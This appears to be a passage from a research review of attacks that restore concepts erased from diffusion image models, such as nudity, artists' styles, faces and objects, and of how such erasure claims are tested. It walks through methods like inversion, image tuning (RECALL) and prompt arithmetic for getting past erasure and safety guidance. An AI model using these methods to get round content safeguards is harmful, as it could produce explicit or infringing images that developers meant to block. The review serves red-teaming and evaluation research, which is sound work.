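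In a toy example, the latent is a single number, the denoiser predicts half of whatever it receives, $a_t=1$ and $b_t=-0.2$. The sampler turns 1.0 into 0.9. DDIM inversion starts from 0.9 and estimates the original as 0.99. Repeating the calculation with each new estimate gives 0.999 and then 0.9999.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) applied ReNoise to models from nine erasure methods, all built on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They inverted pictures of nudity, churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench, as well as pictures in Van Gogh's style, using a caption to guide each inversion. They then ran the sampler forwards from the resulting noise and compared the output with the original picture.

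Finding some noise for a picture isn't much of an achievement, because inversion assigns noise to almost any picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore checked whether it resembled the noise that a random seed produces. They used the negative log-likelihood, which for Gaussian noise is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z_T)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\lVert z_T\rVert_2^2$$

where $k=16{,}384$, the number of values in the latent. A lower score means more likely noise. Random draws average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90.

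The team calculated these scores for pictures of the erased concept, for ordinary photos from the COCO collection, and for random draws. They measured the gaps with the earth mover's distance, the amount by which one would have to shift one distribution to match another. Their relative distance is

$$d=\frac{\text{distance from erased-concept pictures to random draws}}{\text{distance from ordinary photos to random draws}}$$

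They argue that if erasure works, only unlikely noise should produce the concept, so $d$ should be high. A value near 1 means that the noise behind pictures of the concept is about as likely as the noise behind ordinary photos.

The next table compares ESD with the original model. Reconstruction quality is measured in decibels. Higher values mean the reconstruction is closer to the original picture, and Rusanovsky and colleagues treat 25 or more as high quality.

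| Concept | Quality, ESD | Quality, original model | $d$, ESD | $d$, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.24 | 34.21 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Church | 28.76 | 28.71 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.47 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93 | 28.97 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 27.27 | 27.61 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

The ESD models behave almost exactly like the model with nothing erased. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that earlier methods did not truly erase concepts. The results show that ESD hardly changed the likelihood of the noise behind these pictures. But a test that can't detect erasure would also give nearly identical results for models with and without it.

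### What inversion can and cannot detect

The toy example suggests why reconstruction is such weak evidence. Running the step forwards again returns almost exactly 0.9, and it would with many other denoisers, even ones that had learned nothing about the picture, as long as the repeated estimates converged.

The tench results suggest the same thing. Reconstruction quality was 31.41 decibels on the original model and on all seven erased ones, so the remaining error probably came from compressing and decoding the picture. The same doubt applies to the inversion method of Xiang and colleagues, which reconstructs pictures without a caption.

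The likelihood score is a stricter test, but it depends only on the latent's length, $\lVert z_T\rVert_2$, so it doesn't measure how the values are arranged. Noise with a faint outline of a church would score as ordinary if it had the right length. A high likelihood also doesn't mean that a random seed would ever produce anything close to that noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues note that a latent full of zeros has the best possible score but produces a poor picture.

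Because $d$ is a ratio of two distances, it can hide what erasure did. In a model erased with EraseDiff, the noise behind nude images moved to more than five times its distance in the original model. But the noise behind ordinary photos moved to nearly 14 times its original distance, so $d$ for nudity fell to 0.54, which looks like complete failure.

The results of the inversion and random-seed tests differ most clearly for SalUn and FMN. With random noise, SalUn produced nudity in 2.2% of images and FMN in 81.1%. With inverted noise, a detector found nudity in every reconstruction from both, and their values of $d$ were 1.39 and 1.34. The inversion result matters to someone who already has a picture and wants the model to reproduce or edit it, but it gives almost no information about how often a user with a prompt would see the concept.

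Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several noise patterns that would generate the same picture. They started from ten unrelated photos, adjusted each photo's latent until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and then ran diffusion inversion. The resulting patterns were far apart, but most still produced recognisable versions of the target. The team suggests that erasure may be intractable if so many starting points lead to the same image.

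However, these latents already differed before the denoiser was involved, so the variety may come mainly from the image decoder, which can turn different latents into nearly the same picture and which these erasure methods don't change. Quality was also lower, at 23.08 decibels for churches on ESD. In this test ESD's value of $d$ was well above the original model's (4.47 compared with 2.94), so erasure may have had some effect, though the test used only five pictures per concept.

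### Tuning a starting image

A web service may not let users set the initial noise, but it may accept a picture with the prompt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, introduce RECALL, an attack that tunes this picture and leaves the prompt unchanged. The attacker needs the erased model's weights and one reference picture of the concept, but not the original model. For a church, it works like this:

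1. Mix the reference picture with random noise, using one part picture to three parts noise.
2. Compress the mixture and the untouched reference to latents, $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
3. Add noise to both and have the erased model predict it, with the same prompt each time.
4. Adjust $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ so that the two predictions match, and occasionally replace 5% of it with $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
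5. Decode $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to a picture and give it to the erased model with the prompt.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{\mathrm{ref},t},c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{\mathrm{adv},t},c,t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

If both latents receive the same noise, making $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ a copy of $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would reduce the loss to zero. The repeated mixing also moves $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ toward $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the mixture began with a 25% share of the reference and nothing else changed it, ten rounds of mixing would raise that share to about 55%.

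On one set of nudity prompts, the average success rates over ten erasure methods were:

| Input | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 24.30 |
| Reference picture alone | 9.01 |
| Prompt and a picture of random noise | 10.49 |
| Prompt and reference picture | 27.74 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.87 |
| RECALL | 80.77 |

Uploading the reference picture with the prompt raised the success rate by only about three percentage points over the prompt alone. Simple copying therefore doesn't explain RECALL's success, at least if the reference picture and RECALL's own picture went through the model with the same settings.

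Oddly, a tuned picture did much better than the reference it was supposed to imitate. Repeated tries may explain this, since RECALL runs for up to 50 steps and stops as soon as the concept reappears. A fairer control would also give the plain reference picture 50 tries, with fresh noise each time.

The published aim is to minimise the loss, but the detailed update rule adds the gradient, which would increase it. This is probably a misprint, but if the code does the same, the attack isn't imitating the reference.

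### Comparing words, vectors and latents

M-ErasureBench, a benchmark by Weng and colleagues, tests text prompts, learned vectors and latents from DDIM inversion on the same erased models, so their results can be compared. For vectors and latents, the attacker prepares the input using either the erased model (white-box) or the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 (labeled black-box in the benchmark). The figures are the percentages of images in which a detector found the erased object, averaged over ten everyday classes.

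| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

The contrast is clearest with Receler, whose adversarial training kept Ring-A-Bell's prompts from doing better than ordinary ones and reduced the success of learned vectors, but made little difference to white-box latents. This makes sense because the training uses adversarial prompts, and an inverted latent doesn't need a prompt.

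Weng and colleagues also tried sampling with the prompts "image", "object" and the name of the erased class. With white-box latents, the empty prompt gave recovery rates over 92% on all three models and "image" gave over 70%, while the class name still gave over 50%. Naming the concept made recovery less likely, as one would expect from a method like ESD, which makes the name steer generation away from the concept.

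In the white-box test with an empty prompt, the same model turns the picture into noise and back, so a high rate is almost guaranteed if the inversion is accurate.

Using the original model for the inversion makes the test more informative, because the erased model then regenerates the image with different weights. UCE still returned the object 95.2% of the time, which suggests that it barely changed the predictions made without a prompt. ESD's rate fell to 57.3%, so its fine-tuning probably did change them. This doesn't show that ESD removed the object, since any change to those predictions, even an unrelated one, could prevent the model from reconstructing the image.

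Weng and colleagues' defence, IRECE, pauses the sampler at an early step, uses attention maps to locate the erased object, and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. With white-box latents and an empty prompt, it reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% on ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% on UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% on Receler. Like NP and SLD, it protects only when the attacker doesn't control the sampler.

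IRECE also gives a clue to where the object came from. Once the relevant part of the latent was gone, the models often filled the gap with something else, so they evidently relied on the latent for much of the object. But an empty prompt doesn't mention an aeroplane, so even the original model might not put one back.

### Did the picture supply the concept?

The objection raised earlier about learned vectors is much stronger for latents, because a latent can hold the complete picture. If that picture reappears, this may only show that the erased model can output what the latent already contained.

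The controls suggested for learned vectors would also distinguish copying from generating here. Researchers could run the same attack on a model that never learned churches, or give the erased model a photo of an object invented after the original model was trained. If the model that never learned churches produced them as often as the erased model did, or if the erased model reconstructed the new object as accurately as it did a church, an accurate church would not be evidence that the erased model retained the concept.

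Rusanovsky and colleagues came closest to such a control with a scrambled picture. They cut an image of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. Reconstruction quality was only 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact picture. The scrambled picture's noise was also much less likely, with an NLL about seven standard deviations above the average, while the intact picture's was about two below it. So inversion works better on some pictures than others. But the model may have done worse on the scrambled picture only because it is unlike any normal photo, so the test doesn't show that the model recognised the intact picture as a church.

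A more demanding test would require the model to add something that the reference didn't contain. Researchers could increase the noise in a church picture until a model that had never learned churches turned it into a barn or a house. If the erased model still drew a church from the same latent, it would be adding the missing parts. Researchers should also discard outputs that closely match the reference, and prompt for a setting or viewpoint that differs from it.

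### Rebuilding a concept by arithmetic

Concept arithmetic avoids the copying problem because it uses no pictures. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, exploit the fact that a sampler can follow several prompts at once. Define the pull of a prompt $c$ as the guidance bracket multiplied by the guidance scale:

$$g(c)=\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

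The user can have the sampler add or subtract any number of pulls. In the original model, these pulls often add up sensibly, so the pull of "sports car" is close to the pull of "car" plus the pull of "fast".

Suppose a developer has erased zebras. The attacker asks for a zebra in a field, adds the pull of a zebra-shaped cake, and subtracts the pull of a plain cake:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+g(\text{zebra in a field})+g(\text{cake in the shape of a zebra})-g(\text{cake})$$

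The hope is that the subtraction cancels the cake and leaves the zebra. Petsiuk and Saenko explain why this might work by modelling the erased pull as a mixture:

$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+\left(1-\lambda(c)\right)g^*(c)$$

Here $g^*$ is the original model's pull and $y_0$ is whatever the erasure put in place of the concept. The number $\lambda(c)$ is 1 where the erasure is complete and 0 where it has no effect. They assume that $\lambda$ shrinks as a prompt's meaning moves away from the erased name. For a target $c_t$ and a distant detour $c_d$, such as the cake, this gives

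$$g(c_t+c_d)-g(c_d)\;\to\;g^*(c_t+c_d)-g^*(c_d)=g^*(c_t)$$

which is the original pull towards a zebra.

As an invented example, suppose the first number in each pull represents zebra and the second represents cake. The erasure replaces zebras with nothing, so $y_0=(0,0)$.

| Prompt | Original pull | $\lambda$ | Erased pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Cake in the shape of a zebra | (1, 1) | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.7) |
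| Cake | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |

Subtracting the last pull from the middle one gives (0.7, −0.3), which restores most of the pull toward the zebra and adds a slight push away from cake.

This works only if the pulls add up in the original model but not in the erased one. If they also added up in the erased model, subtracting the cake would leave $g(c_t)$, the pull that the erasure changed. The mixture formula is also a simplification, because a single $\lambda$ will rarely describe how all 16,384 values changed. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the method works.

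Another version of the attack subtracts the concept that the erasure used as a replacement. If AC has redirected zebras to horses and left horses alone, then

$$g(\text{zebra})-g(\text{horse})=(1-\lambda)\left[g^*(\text{zebra})-g^*(\text{horse})\right]$$

Any remaining trace of the difference between a zebra and a horse is now isolated, and the attacker can amplify it. If the erasure were complete, $\lambda$ would be 1 and there would be no trace to amplify.

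Petsiuk and Saenko tested these attacks on AC, ESD and UCE with more than a dozen erased objects and characters, using 20 prompts per concept and five seeds per prompt. They counted images whose CLIP score for the concept exceeded a threshold based on the original model's images. The attacks raised the recovery rate for all three methods, most for AC with its recommended 100 training steps. Doubling AC's training weakened the attacks, but they still worked. The attacks were less effective against ESD and UCE, but sometimes recovered concepts that never appeared under normal sampling.

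The attacker supplies only words here, so the zebra's stripes and shape have to come from the weights. It is less clear how much the arithmetic contributes. Added description by itself can recover an erased object, so "a cake in the shape of a zebra" might weaken the erasure without any subtraction. All three attacks that Petsiuk and Saenko measured on objects subtract something, so their rates don't separate the two effects. CLIP might also give a fairly high score to a striped cake.

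The attack doesn't require the model's weights or a search, only a service that accepts several weighted prompts. Petsiuk and Saenko point out that Midjourney and Stability AI offered this. They did not test SLD, because a user who controls how predictions combine can cancel its safety term. To defend against concept arithmetic, they say, a developer would have to change the model's response to all concepts, not just those near the erased name. That would be hard without damaging the concepts the developer wants to keep.

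## Are nudity, styles, identities and objects equally recoverable?

Attacks can recover erased nudity, styles, identities and objects, and nobody has shown that they recover one kind of concept more reliably than the others. Single experiments often show large differences in recovery between these kinds, but the differences tend to shrink or reverse with a different erasure method, attack or detector.

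The safest comparisons come from studies that attack several kinds of concept in the same way, because separate studies rarely use the same prompts or detector. But even a single study usually uses a different detector for each kind. *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, for example, uses NudeNet for nudity, a style classifier for Van Gogh and an ImageNet classifier for objects.

### One attack on all four kinds

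Pham and colleagues ran concept inversion, which learns a new input vector, on all four kinds of concept. The table averages their results over seven erasure methods.

| Kind (and measure) | Original model | Erased, no attack | Erased, after attack | After attack, as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (% of images recognised) | 77.9 | 9.9 | 57.9 | 74% |
| Identities (% of images recognised) | 90.9 | 8.2 | 65.6 | 72% |
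| Nudity (exposed body parts) | 99.75 | 26.2 | 170.9 | 171% |
| Styles (rating from 1 to 5) | – | 1.31 | 3.7 | – |

The study's text gives 67.13% for identities after the attack, but the figures in its table average 65.6%. Either way, the results for identities and objects are about equal.

Whether identities or objects are easier to recover depends on the erasure method. The attack recovered objects at a higher rate on five of the seven methods, and identities at a higher rate on AC and SA. On AC, it brought identities back to 84% of the original model's rate and objects to only 58%. On ESD, identities reached 67% and objects 77%.

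The 171% for nudity comes from comparing different prompts, so it doesn't mean that erasure made the models draw more nudity. The original model received the I2P prompts as written, and few of those are outright requests for nudity. The erased models received the same prompts with the learned word in front, which made every prompt a request for nudity. A fair baseline would also put that word, or an ordinary word for nudity, in front of the original model's prompts. This could make a large difference, as Ring-A-Bell's stronger requests did on the original model.

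The object and identity tests avoid this problem because the placeholder replaces the name in an otherwise identical prompt. They also measure the share of images that succeed, while a count of body parts has no upper limit and a single image can add several to it. The original's 99.75 must be an average, presumably over categories of body part.

For styles, 50 people rated how confident they were that a picture was in the same style as five real works by the artist. The scale starts at 1, so a score of 1.31 is 8% of the way up and 3.7 is 68%. Pictures from the attack scored higher than those the original model generated from the artist's name, so the ratio of the two scores would exceed 100% here too. This is probably because the team fitted each vector to real works by the artist, and the raters compared the results with works by the same artist.

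### Differences within a kind

Pham and colleagues tested only two faces, both of film actors, and both returned to 72% of the original model's rate. Their ten objects varied far more:

| Object | Original model, % | After attack, average of seven methods, % | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2 | 89.4 | 93% |
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 5.7 | 89% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 72.9 | 88% |
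| Gas pump | 76.6 | 66.9 | 87% |
| French horn | 99.3 | 84.3 | 85% |
| Church | 79.6 | 65.5 | 82% |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 42.4 | 62% |
| Tench | 79.6 | 47.8 | 60% |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 55.2 | 57% |
| English springer | 93.6 | 49.3 | 53% |

French horns and cassette players have similar recovery rates when each is measured as a share of the original model's rate for that object. The raw rate for French horns is about 15 times that for cassette players, but the original model seldom drew a recognisable cassette player either. The shares still range from 53% to 93%, a much wider gap than the two percentage points between objects and identities.

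Recoverability varies just as much between painters. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery of Van Gogh's and Picasso's styles with 50 prompts each, on models from three erasure methods (ESD, EraseAnything and ConceptPrune). The attack it introduces retrains the weights, but it also tested three prompt attacks. The table averages results across the erasure methods and counts an attack as successful if the painter is among the classifier's top three predictions.

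| Attack | Van Gogh, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Picasso, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Van Gogh, Flux | Picasso, Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 10.7 | 51.3 | 14.0 | 36.7 |
| P4D | 29.3 | 64.7 | 12.7 | 32.7 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 14.7 | 72.7 | 15.3 | 56.7 |

Picasso's style comes back two to five times as often as Van Gogh's. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern on Flux, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Picasso's style for 82% of prompts after erasure with ESD and Van Gogh's for 24%. They also used 50 prompts per painter from the ConceptPrune study and a classifier with the same 129 styles, so their result isn't really independent confirmation.

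Neither study gives the original models' scores for these prompts. The classifier may recognise Picasso more readily, or the original models may draw his style better. The second explanation could partly account for the gap on Flux, since *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) observes that Flux seems to have lost many art styles even before erasure. That observation doesn't explain the gap on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

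Most studies represent style with Van Gogh alone. If they had picked Picasso, styles would probably have a reputation for coming back easily.

### How much depends on the detector

Zhang and colleagues attacked ESD models with UnlearnDiffAtk, which adds a few tokens to an ordinary prompt. The table gives their results for six of the erased concepts. The last column is the share of prompts that failed as written but worked after the attack.

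| Erased concept | No attack, % | After attack, % | Failed prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, in top three guesses | 16 | 76 | 71% |
| Nudity | 20 | 76 | 70% |
| Church | 14 | 60 | 53% |
| Parachute | 4 | 54 | 52% |
| Tench | 2 | 36 | 35% |
| Van Gogh, first guess | 2 | 32 | 31% |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 24 | 22% |

The two Van Gogh rows come from the same experiment. His style is harder to recover than almost anything else on the list under the strict rule, but at least as easy as nudity under the loose top-three rule. A random guess among 129 styles would put Van Gogh in the top three only 2.3% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the 76% rate. That rate comes from the paper's table, although its text gives a figure above 80%.

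Zhang and colleagues prefer the loose rule because the classifier's first guess is often not Van Gogh, even for pictures that look like his work to a person. That seems reasonable, but an object had to be the classifier's first guess to count, so it isn't obvious which Van Gogh row to use when comparing styles with objects.

The attack also differed slightly by type of concept. Zhang and colleagues gave it five tokens for nudity and three for styles and objects, because the nudity prompts tend to be much longer.

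The rules for what counts as nudity vary even more. Tae and colleagues report results under a strict rule, which counts five explicit NudeNet categories, and a more permissive one. Switching from the strict rule to the permissive one raised their own attack's average success rate from 40.29% to 54.91% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 50.47% to 68.01% on Flux. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) is more permissive still, counting exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so a picture of someone barefoot could count as a failed erasure. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet also frequently flags censored or non-explicit pictures.

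Differences in implementation can matter more than any of these rules. On Flux with nudity erased by ESD, Jiang and colleagues report a 76.14% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk, while Tae and colleagues report zero. The stricter rule surely accounts for some of this, but it lowered the success rate of Tae and colleagues' own attack by only about 18 points. Both teams had to adapt UnlearnDiffAtk to Flux, and they may have used different ESD settings. Because two studies can differ this much on nudity alone, comparing one study's nudity figure with another's figure for churches is close to meaningless.

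### Breadth, names, overlap and frequency

In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) argue that nudity is more vulnerable to prompt attacks than other concepts because people can express it in many related ways. This is plausible, but they ran attacks only on nudity, so their results can't show whether other concepts are less vulnerable.

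Violence is arguably an even broader concept, and the main difficulty seems to be erasing it in the first place. Before any attack, Jiang and colleagues found violence in 65.53% of images from the original Flux and 54.89% after ESD. ESD reduced nudity much more, from 44.04% to 21.10%. UnlearnDiffAtk then reached 80.85% for violence, but only part of that is recovery, since ESD had left most of the violence in place.

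The number of names a concept has is not a good predictor of how easily it can be recovered, even by hard prompts, which can use only real words, though having many names might help. On ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered "parachute", which has few synonyms, about as often as "church", which has many. In Han and colleagues' transfer experiments, hard prompts worked fairly often for dogs but almost never for painters or for celebrities, a celebrity having one name and perhaps a nickname. Learned vectors, which don't depend on existing words, recovered celebrities readily.

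A concept may also return more easily if it overlaps with concepts the developer keeps, because the erasure has to leave the shared part alone. Chatthee and colleagues measured something close to this overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by comparing concepts with their generic replacements (such as "person" for a celebrity) inside the cross-attention layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for 50 celebrities, 0.61 for 80 everyday objects and 0.65 for 50 art styles.

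On this account, styles should return more easily than celebrities, but Han and colleagues' vectors recovered celebrities much more often than painters. This isn't a decisive test, because similarity to a generic term may not reflect overlap with other celebrities or painters. The similarities for celebrities also ranged from 0.13 to 0.88, so their average is a poor guide to any one person.

Overlap can also lower a score without making recovery any harder. The English springer, a breed of spaniel, has the lowest share in Pham and colleagues' object results. If an attack produced a convincing spaniel of the wrong breed, ResNet-50 would count it as a failure. A garbage truck has fewer lookalikes. However, golf balls and chain saws also scored low, and they aren't easy to mistake for anything else.

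Frequency in the training data is harder to assess, because the object results don't include counts of training images. How well the original model draws an object is a rough substitute, and it doesn't predict recovery. The original model drew golf balls and parachutes equally well, at 96.2%, but the attack restored golf balls to 57% of that rate and parachutes to 93%. Pham and colleagues' film-character experiment suggests that frequency matters for concepts the model has barely seen, but churches, nudity and famous actors are all far more common than that.

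Some of the differences in how recoverable these kinds of concept are probably come from how they were erased. Developers often use different settings for different kinds. ESD, for example, has separate variants for styles and nudity. *VisualErase* trains all the attention layers to remove a style or a face, but for nudity it trains a selected 10% of the weights outside cross-attention. A gap in recovery between nudity and Van Gogh on such models could be due to which weights the developer changed.

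There may be good reasons to treat these kinds of concept differently. When Jiang and colleagues restored concepts on Flux, nudity reappeared in early layers and again in the last of the blocks they examined, while Van Gogh's style reappeared in the middle and later ones. They describe only one example of each, so this may not hold for other styles.

### Do the rankings agree?

Three prompt attacks have been tested on the same five concepts, using ESD models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ReLAPSe-S trains a language model to write the prompts, and RECORD, by Beerens and colleagues, searches for 64 tokens.

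| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, % | ReLAPSe-S, % | RECORD, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 76 | 100 | 71 |
| Church | 60 | 96 | 75 |
| Parachute | 54 | 98 | 45 |
| Van Gogh, first guess | 32 | 44 | 64 |
| Garbage truck | 24 | 82 | 39 |

Nudity ranks first or second in every column, which is the closest thing to a stable pattern. The pattern weakens when no-attack rates are taken into account. In the RECORD study, unaltered prompts already produced nudity in 49.2% of images, and RECORD closed 42% of the remaining gap to 100%, compared with 69% for churches and 63% for Van Gogh. The other rankings vary by column. Van Gogh is last under ReLAPSe-S and third under RECORD, though the RECORD study also used a different classifier.

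In another comparison, whether Van Gogh's style was easier to recover than churches and parachutes depended on the attack. For models that had 
concepts erased with AdvUnlearn, Kolton and colleagues list success rates for ZIUM, which turns a picture into input vectors, of 88% for Van Gogh, 70% for churches and 60% for parachutes. The version of ReLAPSe that trains on many pictures at once scored 64% for Van Gogh, 100% for churches and 98% for parachutes.

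Two studies used ReFlux to recover concepts erased with EraseAnything, and found opposite orders of recoverability. Jiang and colleagues, testing Flux models, recovered objects 95.3% of the time, relationships such as a hug 68.5% and abstractions such as a colour or number 65.6%. Tae and colleagues recovered objects 11.1% of the time, relationships 20.0% and abstractions 38.9%.

There is less evidence that identities can be recovered than recent claims suggest. Kolton and colleagues claim in their abstract to recover "fine-grained identities and styles", but their results cover only nudity, Van Gogh and four objects, with no faces. ReFlux's 92.4% for 50 celebrities is the largest recent result, but the attack changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show whether prompts recover faces as easily as objects.

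The erasure method seems to matter more than the kind of concept. In Chatthee and colleagues' tests on nudity alone, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate ranged from 8% on STEREO to 92% on ESD, UCE and MACE. Concept inversion's success rate ranged from 1% on DUO, a method based on preference training, to 79% on UCE. Both ranges are wider than the range across all the concepts Zhang and colleagues attacked on ESD.

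A reliable ranking would need many more concepts of each kind than two actors and one painter. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, lists 206 concepts, including 79 kinds of object and 40 art styles. Running one attack on a list of that size, and reporting the original model's score for every concept, would show whether recovery rates differ more between faces and objects than between individual objects such as parachutes and golf balls.

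## What makes a test of an erasure claim convincing?

A test of an erasure claim is convincing if people who understood the method tried hard to break it and failed. Many published tests fall short because they use a list of old prompts or an existing attack at its default settings.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem first. Slight changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's error. A defence can block that search without making the classifier any more reliable, an effect called gradient masking. For example, if the defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the search. The pictures that fool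 the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them with larger steps.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference whose developers claimed security against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding, while others added randomness or ran such long chains of calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed to work around these effects defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, without assuming a stronger attacker than the developers had. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences and defeated them all, although the developers had also tried to tailor attacks to their defences when testing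 them.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A fixed list of prompts stays the same when the defence changes. Suppose a developer collects 100 prompts that recovered churches from an ESD model, then trains a new model until all 100 fail. The attack success rate on the list falls to zero whether the training removed churches or only changed the response to those 100 prompts, so it mostly measures how well the model has memorised the list.

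Searching for adversarial prompts on the finished model usually recovers the erased concept more often than a fixed set of prompts does. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that its erased model produced nudity for 0.8% of the fixed I2P prompts and 4.9% under UnlearnDiffAtk. Both rates are low, but the second is about six times the first. The paper calls UnlearnDiffAtk adaptive because it runs a new search on each model. A stricter definition also requires the attack to change its objective to suit the defence, as Pham and colleagues did for NP and SLD.

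### Searching with the safeguard switched off

Chin and colleagues found something very similar to gradient masking in SLD and NP, the two methods that act during sampling. They ran P4D with the safeguard on during the search and again with it off, then tested all the resulting prompts with it on. The table gives the percentage of nudity prompts that succeeded. P4D-N writes a prompt from scratch, and P4D-K inserts tokens into an ordinary prompt.

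| Model | P4D-N, safeguard on during search | P4D-N, off | P4D-K, on | P4D-K, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 25.67 | 40.98 | 38.69 | 39.11 |
| SLD-Strong | 34.03 | 50.25 | 37.84 | 42.79 |
| NP | 25.44 | 27.93 | 20.36 | 32.46 |

All six rates were higher with the safeguard off during the search. Three of the differences are too small to mean much with only 112 to 209 prompts per model, but the other three are between 12 and 16 percentage points.

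SLD leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The more successful search therefore ran without the safeguard. It looked for another string that would steer the original model towards the same picture, and that string often got past SLD as well. An attacker who knows more about the target should not do worse, because the attacker can always ignore the extra information. When a better-informed attacker does do worse, the search is probably failing for reasons that have little to do with how secure the model is.

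Chin and colleagues call this "information obfuscation", after the gradient-masking work. They suggest that the safeguard limits where the search can go in the embedding space. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested SLD-Max only with the safeguard on would have underestimated P4D-N's success rate by more than a third.

A test can also use prompts found by attacking other models. About half of P4D-N's searches on ESD succeeded, and 94.90% of the prompts they found also worked on SLD-Max. This suggests that searching on ESD and reusing the prompts works better than attacking SLD-Max directly, though the two searches started from different prompts. The transfer figure needs some caution because the same prompts worked only 81.12% of the time on the original model, which has no safeguard.

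### How methods advertised as robust have fared

In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which trains a text encoder adversarially. They tested it mainly with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack some of them had helped create. They call this attack unseen because the training uses a loss like that of another attack, P4D. But with enough pictures the two losses would favour the same prompts, so the test is weaker than "unseen" suggests.

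UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity for 21.13% of prompts, compared with 73.24% on ESD. The developers also ran concept inversion, which reached 39.44%. Across nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects, UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 9% and concept inversion 37%, so the original study already showed that learned vectors were the larger weakness. Later attacks did better still:

| Concept erased with AdvUnlearn | UnlearnDiffAtk, developers' test | Concept inversion, developers' test | ReLAPSe-M | ZIUM |
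|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 2 | 28 | 64 | 88 |
| Church | 6 | 36 | 100 | 70 |
| Parachute | 14 | 48 | 98 | 60 |

These columns measure different things because ReLAPSe-M uses several prompts per test case, while ZIUM supplies vectors fitted to a picture of the concept. Still, ReLAPSe-M produces ordinary text, so AdvUnlearn's low scores under UnlearnDiffAtk did not mean that typed prompts were safe.

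Published results for UnlearnDiffAtk on AdvUnlearn's nudity model range from 3.40% to 64.79%. *BARRIER* (2026) and *UnHype* (2026), which present new erasure methods, both report the lowest figure. The highest comes from Li and colleagues, who use AdvUnlearn as a baseline for AEGIS. That figure matches the one Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported for a weaker variant of AdvUnlearn that trains the denoiser instead of the text encoder. AEGIS also edits the denoiser, so the comparison may be fair, but a reader who saw only the AEGIS table would underestimate AdvUnlearn's main version.

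*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the robust erasure methods had been tested only against attacks that change a few prompt tokens. It also shows that concept inversion defeats RECE, as it does other erasure methods. Because the STEREO method trains against concept inversion, testing it with that attack mainly shows whether the training worked.

*BARRIER* lists STEREO's nudity rates as 4.21% under UnlearnDiffAtk, 2.10% under Ring-A-Bell and 4.21% under concept inversion. *UnHype* gives the same first two figures, and the two papers' tables also match to the second decimal for the original model and for image quality. The matching figures almost certainly come from one experiment, probably STEREO's own, so the two tables don't count as separate confirmations.

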